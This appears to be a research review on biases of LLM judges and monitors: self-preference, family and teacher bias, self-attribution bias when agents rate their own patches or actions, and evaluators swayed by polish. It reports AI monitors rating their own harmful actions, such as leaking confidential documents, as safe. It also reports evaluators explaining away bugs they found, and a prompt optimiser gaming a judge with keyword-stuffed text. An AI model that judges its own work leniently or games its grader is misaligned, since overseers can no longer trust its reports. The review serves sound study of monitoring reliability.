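judge's score = judge's generosity + β × human score + self bonus + family bonus

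Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human raters. The self bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers from related models. GPT and Claude judges gave related models a bonus, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored their own answers.

The self-bias was around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. This is small, but about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human scores were noisy, with an agreement statistic of only 0.28 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the self-bias estimate could include some real differences in quality. But the results were similar when judges from other families served as the reference.

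*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers to 194 open-ended prompts, and no judge saw its own answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with a Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other judges, while Yi's won 49.7% with a Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Both families therefore gained 7.6 percentage points from a related judge, and the average gain across all four families was 6.7 points. A simpler measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than other families, made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16.0 points, and Yi look neutral, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's were the weakest.

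Judges may favor related models in large part because the text is familiar to them. A judge gave each token in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave to tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this does not prove that familiarity was the cause.

### Models trained on a judge's output

Two models can be related even when different companies made them. Developers often train a new model, called the student, on text from a stronger model, the teacher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a teacher favors its students. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two small base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The teachers then judged pairs of students on 1,305 new questions.

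The preference leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same student. If a student wins 60% of the time when its teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two students. For the Mistral students, it was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students followed the same pattern. Every large score in this experiment involved Gemini, though Li and colleagues call the problem widespread.

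The bias weakened as the relationship became more distant. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' own series, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 2.8% when they were from older series, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0. The score stayed near 20% when the teacher was a student of the judge, so the preference can pass through two rounds of training.

The judges were no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, but a small classifier distinguished the three groups of students 82% of the time. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. A company that buys its supervisor and worker agents from different developers may therefore still have related models, and may be unable to find out because developers rarely disclose all their training data.

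### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure self-preference without human scores. Two outside judges, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored answers by 20 models to 100 general requests. The researchers treated answers as equal if their scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then compared its own answer with an equal one in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own both times. They then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

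Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of the pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points, so it favored other models' answers. Eight models significantly favored themselves, nine favored others and three did neither. Claude's result contrasts with its ratio of 1.8 on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that a judge's bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another.

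The baseline shows how often LongCat chooses other models' answers, but not how often other judges choose LongCat's. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges like, it will often choose its own answers even if it has no bias toward itself. Keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge, as Awuni and colleagues did, would test this.

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response that won the most criteria won overall. Across four strongly biased models, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the bias of the other three fell by less than 20% on average.

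### Pooling judges from several developers

A company can also have several judges vote, so that no single model family decides. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of the five judges in the LiveCodeBench table. The ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code, from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and from 1.3 to 0.5 for Llama 4 Maverick's. On IFEval, the changes were small and none was statistically significant, but accuracy stayed the same or improved.

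A majority of five needs three votes, so whenever the panel passed GPT-5's faulty code, at least two judges from other developers had passed it too. The remaining 4.2 therefore probably means that some of GPT-5's original ratio reflects errors that are hard for any judge to see. Pooling can't correct errors that most of the judges share. On criteria that every model had failed, the five judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would produce, so they tended to pass the same failures.

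The choice of judges also affects the outcome. Awuni and colleagues found that replacing a panel of one judge from each of the four families with a panel in which one judge shared a family with a candidate changed 18.5% of outcomes. Even so, their panel matched the human verdict on only 57.1% of the 266 pairs where two human raters agreed. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%.

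### Would the findings survive an equally wrong answer?

Roytburg and colleagues' proxy test replaces a judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. No published study appears to have applied it to checklist grading or to family preference. The tests that GPT-5 and another model both failed come closest to doing so, but two programs can fail the same test in different ways. One may crash while the other returns a number that is off by one. A stricter version would compare programs that return the same wrong result.

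GPT-5's self-preference on code would probably shrink under that test but not disappear, since it was still large on the shared failures. The small ratios on IFEval could easily vanish. For family preference, the test would compare a related model's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from an unrelated model. Awuni and colleagues and Li and colleagues had different judges assess the same answers, so differences in quality can't easily explain their results. But they used mostly open-ended questions, so their results don't show whether a judge would also pass a related model's work when it is plainly wrong.

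## Coding agents rating their own patches

Developers often ask a coding agent whether a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) is correct in the same conversation where the agent wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tend to rate a patch more favorably there than in a new conversation. Their experiment changes only how the model receives the patch, so it doesn't have to adjust for quality, unlike studies of self-preference, which compare answers by different authors.

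### One patch, three presentations

A conversation with a chat model alternates between user turns and assistant turns, and the model normally writes the text in the assistant turns. In the same-turn condition, the user describes a bug and asks the model to write a patch and then rate "your patch" for correctness, and the model does both in a single reply.

In the previous-turn condition, the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn. The user then asks the model to rate "the above patch", and the model answers in a new turn. Nobody tells the model that it wrote the patch, but the layout of the conversation implies that it did.

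In the third condition, the baseline, the user pastes the patch into a fresh context as a proposed solution and asks for a rating on the same scale. Self-attribution bias is how much more favorable the rating is in either of the first two conditions than in the baseline. If a patch scores 4 out of 10 in a fresh context and 7 in a later turn, the bias is 3 points.

The researchers also varied who actually wrote the patch. In an on-policy test, the model rates work it generated. In an off-policy test, it rates a fixed example from another model or a person. Researchers can make an off-policy patch look like the model's own by inserting it into an assistant turn, a technique called prefilling. Developers often test a judge on stored examples, which are off-policy, and then have it check its own work.

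### The patches and the models

The correctness test used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects on GitHub. Each problem comes with tests, so the researchers knew which patches worked. A second test measured whether models notice that their own code is unsafe. The researchers planted fake maintainer comments in the project's files to encourage insecure code, such as database queries that an attacker could hijack. They kept only the patches that followed this advice. The model then rated the security risk of its patch or decided whether to approve it.

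Two other tests covered agents that use computers. One used 200 ready-made scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the other, an agent handling corporate email was threatened with replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. The paper reports testing ten models but lists eleven, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The most recent is GPT-5, from August 2025, so none is current.

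### Wrong patches gain the most

The main result for correctness is a fall in AUROC, here the chance that a judge rates a random working patch above a random failing one. These are the figures for patches by GPT-5:

| Presentation | Rated by GPT-5 (on-policy) | Rated by Claude Sonnet 4 (off-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | not reported |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |

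GPT-5 scored the failing patch higher than the working one in about 1% of pairs when it rated them in a fresh context, and in about 11% when it rated each patch in the same turn it wrote it. Raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change AUROC, so general leniency can't explain why AUROC fell. Failing patches' scores rose more than those of working patches, which narrowed the gap between them, perhaps partly because working patches already scored near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

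On the unsafe patches, models gave lower risk ratings to code they had just written. In one setting, changing how a patch was presented made approval five times as likely. How much this matters depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 5% is far less serious than one from 15% to 75%. Every patch in this test was insecure, so the result doesn't show whether the models became more lenient toward safe code.

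Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction, in which a model rated its own action as riskier, were five to ten times rarer. However, the computer-use analysis left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action. Models may have objected most strongly in those cases, so leaving them out could make the bias look larger.

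Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce its bias on unsafe code, though the bias weakened in some cases when the reasoning was long. Khullar and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes the patch seem less like something the model has just written.

### Problems with the figures

An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a judge that reads a patch without running it. It is more surprising because, according to the appendix, the researchers chose problems that an older and weaker model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to solve. They wanted cases where a wrong patch would be plausible, which should make it difficult to tell from a working one. The failing patches may have been easier to spot than the researchers intended.

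The number of patches could also matter, but the paper doesn't give it for these AUROCs. If only ten patches had passed their tests, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.10, the entire reported fall. With hundreds of working patches, a fall of that size would be much stronger evidence.

A reader raised a related problem in a comment on *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the team's post on the forum LessWrong about this work. In the post's charts, patches by different models receive similar ratings even in a fresh context, and GPT-5's patches seem to score lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. A judge that separates working from failing patches almost perfectly should usually rate the stronger programmer's patches higher. The 0.99 figures are all for patches by GPT-5, so judges may separate other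 models' patches less well.

The difference between the table's two columns may also reflect a change of rater rather than the origin of the patch. According to the caption of the figure that plots these ratings, GPT-5 gave the on-policy ratings and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the off-policy ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 might simply be less prone to the bias. The main text, however, attributes both sets of ratings to Claude Sonnet 4. It also reports an off-policy result for the same-turn condition, which the methods section says the researchers left out.

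The comparison down the GPT-5 column doesn't have this problem, because the rater stays the same. A separate analysis gives better evidence that the bias is stronger on-policy. Models rated their own and one another's patches, first in a fresh context and then with each patch presented as if it were the rater's own earlier output. Ratings rose most when the rater and author were the same model, so the wording of the prompt or the patch's presence earlier in the conversation is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

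Off-policy results were less consistent on other tasks. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, a 2025 version of the work, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. But when the team presented ready-made essays as a model's own by placing them in an assistant turn, seven of ten models rated them as more harmful on average. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points in the model's favor for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

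### What a test on stored patches misses

Suppose a developer wants an agent to check its own patches before submitting them. The developer has the agent rate patches by another model, finds that nearly all the faulty ones score below 7, and makes 7 the pass mark. In use, the agent rates patches it has just written, and it gives an 8 to a faulty patch that would have scored 5 in the test. The agent then submits the patch, which the developer had no reason to expect from the test results.

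Testing judges on stored patches is convenient because a developer can label the patches once and reuse them for every new judge. Prefilling them into an assistant turn makes the test look like real use but doesn't reliably reproduce the bias. To measure the bias, the developer has to let the agent write new patches, have it rate them in the same conversation, and run the tests on each patch to see which ratings were wrong.

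### Telling a model that it wrote the work

Telling a model who wrote a patch affected its ratings much less than placing the patch in an assistant turn did. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context and either told each model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. Each model's average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across these conditions on the ten-point scale.

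Other experiments, including one by Chae and colleagues with labeled story ingredients, have found that wording has larger effects. An earlier paper, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), examined choice-supportive bias, the human tendency to describe an option more favorably after choosing it. One agent chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. A second agent was told of the choice and interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o then scored how favorable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5.

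Most of the 19 models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits favorably or neutrally, and all 19 interpreted the rejected candidate's unfavorably. When the prompt said "was chosen by you" instead of "was chosen", the average score for the chosen option rose from 2.30 to 3.50 and the score for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3, widening the gap from 3.9 to 5.8 points. The 284 people who took a similar test had a gap of 4.28 points, which was larger than many of the models' gaps.

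The gap was already 3.9 points without the words "by you". Much of the bias may therefore come from being told that somebody chose the candidate, which could suggest that the candidate was better. The reported significance tests compare chosen with rejected options under each wording, but don't test whether adding "by you" widened the gap. The task also gives a judge more freedom than code review does, because a neutral trait such as attention to detail can be presented as a strength or a weakness, while a security hole in a patch exists regardless of who wrote it.

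### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic uses Claude models to review records of how other Claude models behaved in its safety audits, so favoritism between them could hide misconduct. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a report on a model's pre-release tests) describes a test for this favoritism. A weaker model generated trajectories, some of which included unacceptable actions such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Claude then scored how safe the behavior was, after being told in the prompt either that Claude had produced the trajectory or that another company's leading model had.

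Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more lenient when they believed Claude was the author, especially when the prompt also reminded them that they were Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference in scores was less than 0.2 points out of ten. Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favoritism in three of four versions of the test. When Anthropic repeated the test in April on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the difference was below 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

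The bias has since reappeared at a low level. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show it clearly, at 0.1 points out of ten. A difference that small would rarely change a verdict unless the score was already close to the pass mark.

These tests change only the stated author. The trajectories in the February and April tests came from a model that was not being tested, so that a judge could not recognize its own work. This isolates the effect of the label but excludes the on-policy case, in which Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias. A model could score zero on Anthropic's test and still be lenient toward an action it had just taken in the same conversation.

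### Reviewing in a fresh context

The simplest remedy is to copy the patch and the information needed to judge it into a new conversation, which removes the cue that the model is rating its own earlier turn. The fresh-context ratings reported on LessWrong showed little sign that models were systematically more lenient toward their own patches than toward other models'. But Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed far more of its own failing code than of other models', so a fresh context may not remove every form of self-preference.

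Reviewing a patch in a new context takes more computation than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation, because the reviewer has to read the material again instead of reusing earlier processing. The reviewer also needs enough of that material to judge the patch. If the developer leaves out the original request along with the conversation, the reviewer can't tell whether a well-written patch solves the right problem.

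*Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model that reviewed only the finished work in a new session did better than one that reviewed its work twice in the session that produced it. Reviewing twice in the same session was not clearly better than reviewing once. However, the reviews differed in language, which may explain part of the new session's advantage.

Some deployed systems already separate the two contexts. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a code-review system at GA technologies. When a developer requests a review, Kleene starts three types of reviewer agent without giving them the conversation history of the agent that launches them. One type uses only the source code, another consults outside sources, and the third reads the review rules that apply to the code.

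A supervisor agent that receives a worker agent's report as an incoming message is in a similar position to a reviewer in a fresh context. Self-attribution bias should therefore be weak, even if both agents run on the same model, although Khullar and colleagues did not test this arrangement. The risk is greater when one agent does the work and approves it in the same conversation. The experiments covered only short exchanges, so it's unclear how large the bias would be after hundreds of steps.

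Models can improve their own work by reviewing it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a reviewer saw a programming problem and a draft solution but could not run the code. When Codex GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, the share that passed the tests rose from 71.6% to 84.5%. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed Codex's drafts, the share rose to 89.7%. Review did not help drafts written by Claude. The useful reviews fixed a small flaw in a mostly sound program, but some reviews replaced a working program with one that failed.

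## Polished but faulty software, and evaluators that approve it

A reviewer that had no part in writing a program can still wrongly approve it because it looks finished. The program can have an attractive interface and tidy code while its main feature does nothing. Anthropic published one of the fullest accounts of this problem in March 2026. In it, Prithvi Rajasekaran, whom InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, describes a system in which Claude agents build whole applications from a short prompt and a separate Claude agent decides whether the work is good enough.

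### Agreeing on "done" before any code exists

Applications from Rajasekaran's earlier systems often looked impressive but had bugs in use. The agents that built them also praised their own mediocre work, which is consistent with self-attribution bias. The new system therefore divides the job among three agents. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator writes the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator tests each sprint and passes or fails it.

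Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. The resulting "sprint contract" turns the deliberately general specification into behaviors that the evaluator can test. For one application, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for a single feature, the level editor.

The evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running program as a user would, and it also tests the state of the database. It then scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each score has a minimum, and a sprint that falls below any of them goes back to the generator with detailed feedback. A high score for visual design therefore can't make up for a low score for functionality. But the evaluator assigns the scores,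 so the minimums don't help if it scores a broken feature too generously.

### What the evaluator caught and what it let through

Rajasekaran had a single agent and the full system each build a program for making retro video games, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked about right at first, but the game's characters did not respond to any input because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. Nothing on the screen showed this fault. The full system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that worked, with some rough edges. The character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and one level had a wall too high to jump.

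The evaluator needed a lot of work before it was useful. "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent," Rajasekaran wrote. In early runs, it identified real problems, then explained them away as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs.

To correct this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for points of disagreement with its judgments, and rewrote the prompt to address them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly. Rajasekaran nevertheless found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. *NORA* (2026), which describes a research agent for spatial data, similarly reports that evaluations were overconfident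 when the agent's developers removed the separation between the two roles.

When Anthropic released the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The evaluator was now unnecessary for tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music-production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator praised the design but found faults that a screenshot would not have revealed. In one round, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in the next, that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

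This is one developer's account of a few runs, and the same person tuned the evaluator and decided when its judgments were reasonable. The account doesn't include the share of faulty work the evaluator passed or the share of good work it failed. The comparison with a single agent doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the full system also had a planner and worked in sprints.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) gives error rates of this kind for a much simpler evaluator, which read at most the last eight messages of simulated retail customer-service runs and could not query the database. The evaluator rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Evaluators with tools can also do damage while testing. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) reports that a review caught a letter-case error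 on one task and that extra verification disrupted a working virtual machine on another.

### Code that reads well

A judge that only reads code has less evidence than one that runs it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, compared a judge's scores with human experts' scores while building agents that rewrite their own prompts to improve. One software package contained a screen component that subscribed to a stream of events when it opened but didn't unsubscribe when it closed. Each use leaked memory, and the old code kept responding to events after the screen had closed. The judge gave the package 4 out of 5 overall, and the human expert gave it 2.

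The gap was wider for a service that repeatedly reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which eventually crashes the program under sustained load. The judge gave its robustness a 4, praising its conventional names and style, while the human expert gave it a 1. Wahi found that clear names, clean structure and descriptive comments generally raised the judge's scores. A reader can see these qualities directly in the code, but finding a memory leak requires noticing a missing instruction and working out what happens as the program runs.

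The code in a third package contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi calls this "misvaluation" rather than inattention, because the judge had examined the faulty code and treated the fault as a strength.

In an early prototype, a broken prompt made the judge's output unreadable, so the scoring program substituted a 3 for every score. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, which means that giving every package a 3 was slightly more accurate than using the judge's scores.

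Wahi also found judges that failed correct work. In one contract review, an agent flagged an unlawful 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed the agent for missing a stray semicolon. In another, the agent and a human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement but explained the problem differently. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

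The program that rewrote the agents' prompts learned to exploit this. It made an agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in contracts. Judges that respond to wording could therefore be too lenient or too harsh, depending on the case.

Wahi reports selected cases from a single family of models and doesn't give the rate of each kind of error. The cases show that these errors happen in production systems, but measuring how much style affects a score requires controlled experiments.

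### Changing the style and keeping the facts

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered a model's answers in several ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge each version against another model's answers. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and having a model rewrite them in a sarcastic tone without changing any facts lowered it by 96%.

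The sarcastic rewrites were meant to be obnoxious, so people might have marked them down heavily too, but the researchers did not test this. They also had four judges rate style, correctness and other qualities alongside an overall verdict. The overall verdict had an average correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.881 with correctness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, because a favorable overall impression may also raise the style rating (the halo effect).

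*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges catch plausible but wrong work. Language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and 14 models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback that six of the models wrote. Most judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but typically less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

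Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so raw accuracy would hide this weakness. If a judge accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones, about 6% of the items it approves are still invalid, compared with 7.5% before judging.

A majority vote of the 14 judges caught even fewer of the invalid items (19.2%). Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid items. The models are old and the study covers one kind of task, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges.

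*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated style from correctness more carefully. For 2,092 questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a flawed one with a single planted error. The researchers then made two more versions of each pair without changing the meaning, one in more formal language and one with the flawed answer about twice as long. Seven judges had to pick the better answer in each pair, and most were right over 90% of the time on most measures.

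The judges did worse on 245 harder pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on both the plain and polished versions of 84.7% of them, and GPT-4o-mini of only 15.9%. GPT-4o-mini's result is weak evidence about the effect of polish, because it recognized only 12.5% of the invented facts in these pairs. The evidence from Llama-3.3-70B is clearer. It was right on both the plain and polished versions of 73.9% of the pairs, but on both the plain and lengthened versions of only 32.2%, so lengthening the flawed answer must have changed its choice from right to wrong on at least 41.7% of them. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose these from pairs that at least one judge got wrong.

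Fluency has a similar effect when a judge sees the reasoning behind an answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) broke the flow of the reasoning by inserting true statements, which made almost all the judges less likely to accept the answer.

### Missing a flaw and discounting it

A judge can approve faulty work because it missed the flaw or because it noticed the flaw and discounted it. Rajasekaran's untuned evaluator did both: its superficial tests missed some bugs, and it approved work despite others that it had found. If a judge accepts all work in which it notices nothing wrong, then

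share of faulty work accepted = (1 − s) + s × d

where s is the share of faulty items in which the judge notices the flaw, and d is the share of those that it accepts anyway. Suppose it reviews 100 faulty programs, notices the flaw in 60 and approves half of those. It accepts 40 + 30 = 70 faulty programs. If better tools help it notice 90 flaws and it still discounts half, it accepts 10 + 45 = 55. If the tools stay the same but a fixed rule rejects any program with a confirmed flaw, it accepts 40. Tools alone are not enough, because some tool-using judges override their own findings.

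Feuer and Jain and their colleagues recorded scores and labels, which don't show which failure occurred. To find out, an investigator has to read the judge's reasoning and compare it with the verdict. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 224 high-school students' answers to mathematics exam questions. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified an algebra mistake and called it a "Major Error", but gave the answer 11 points out of 14, while the human expert gave it 2.

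The judge had given credit for later steps that followed logically from the mistake. Many teachers do the same, but under this exam's marking scheme the mistake invalidated much of the later work. Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 64 answers, and the researchers attributed 26 of these differences to disagreement over how severely to penalize a mistake. When a second person regraded 50 answers, none of the new scores differed from the first person's by two points or more.

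The researchers rewrote 72 misjudged answers in a standard style, and Gemini's scores for 64 of them were still off by at least two points. Polish therefore doesn't explain most of these errors. A judge can give too little weight to a flaw even when the work isn't especially well presented.

Omissions are particularly easy to miss because there is nothing on the page to notice. On another set of difficult pairs, Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, but it chose the better answer only 36.7% of the time when the flawed answer left out an important qualification. There were only 30 such pairs, so it may have done no worse than guessing. A judge faces the same difficulty when a worker agent's report leaves out a failed step.

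A judge can object to faulty work without finding the flaw. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges noticed that an answer relied on a clause no longer in force. One judge, a Gemma model, caught 76% of the faulty answers when any objection counted, but 24% when it had to give the right reason. These figures are rough, because the automatic scoring agreed with a human check on only 35 of 50 replies, but they suggest that a judge can notice far fewer flaws than its rejection rate would indicate.

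*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tested AI reviewers on nearly 150 scientific papers with deliberately introduced errors of logic, and the reviewers generally missed the errors. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers of unsound papers often raised concerns about integrity but still recommended acceptance. Adding explicit integrity checks sometimes made acceptance more likely.

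Other evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. *PRISM* (2026) found that reviews by five automated systems scored almost the same for accepted and rejected papers on measures such as novelty and the flaws they identified. But in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models gave accepted papers higher overall ratings than rejected ones. Gemini's median rating was 8 for accepted papers and 6 for rejected ones, compared with 6 and 4 for human reviewers. A higher pass mark could correct much of Gemini's leniency, because Gemini still tended to rate better papers higher.

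### Whether instructions make a judge stricter

Wahi tried to correct the code judge by rewriting its instructions over six rounds. The table shows how often the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores for 54 code directories, and its average error on the five-point scale.

| Round | Change | Exact match | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
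| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Score limits may have failed because they apply only when the judge notices the leak. The one clear improvement came from making the judge write its explanation before its score, so that it could not choose a number first and then justify it. But the resulting 51.9% represents only three more directories than the original instructions achieved, and Wahi ran each version once. People scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labeled the rest.

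*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller judges on medical and scientific answers and found a different effect of the order of explanation and verdict. Judges that explained first rejected more bad answers but also more good ones. Giving the verdict first produced the highest overall accuracy in five of eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Explaining first may therefore make a judge stricter without making it more accurate.

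Detailed instructions can have the same effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the share of errors that were lenient fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest, but accuracy fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.0%. Based on the error counts, lenient errors fell from about 330 to 249, while harsh ones rose from about 76 to 226. Mao and colleagues found that adding a verification step made grading worse. The share of answers whose grades were off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

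Rajasekaran's tuning may have been more successful because the evaluator had access to the running program. An evaluator that is told to test more features can find new evidence, while a judge that can only read has nothing new to check when it is told to be stricter. But Rajasekaran did not measure how often the tuned evaluator rejected good work, so some of the apparent improvement may have been greater strictness.

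## Judges of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its work is hard to judge because the evidence is spread over a long record and the final screen may not show the result. Most judges of these agents are lenient. On OSReward, a benchmark built by Sun and colleagues, the most accurate judge wrongly accepted 11% of failed runs overall and 30% of the failed runs in a harder subset.

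An earlier benchmark, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. Its main measure was precision, the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded. No judge reached 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. Precision was low partly because the agents failed most tasks in the three largest task collections. When fewer runs succeed, precision falls even if the judge's recall for both successes and failures stays the same.

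### What the judges saw

About 800 of OSReward's 1,500 candidate instructions passed a check that they were unambiguous and feasible. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted them on live websites, an emulated Android phone, and Windows and Ubuntu (Linux) machines with applications and files. Three annotators judged each run, and they all agreed 75% of the time. Senior reviewers decided the rest and discarded runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

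The annotators counted an answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or checked it on the machine, even if it was correct. A user might not apply this rule, but the judges' prompt included it.

Each judge received the instruction, the agent's written reasoning and actions at every step, and the last five screenshots. It had no tools. In a 100-step run, it therefore relied on the agent's text for everything before those screenshots. The judges were lenient even though the prompt warned that this text might falsely claim success and that a listed action might not have worked.

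### Lenient and strict judges

The table gives success recall and failure recall, in percent, for six of the 27 judges.

| Judge | Success recall, full set | Failure recall, full set | Success recall, hard set | Failure recall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
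| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 30.2 | 77.3 |

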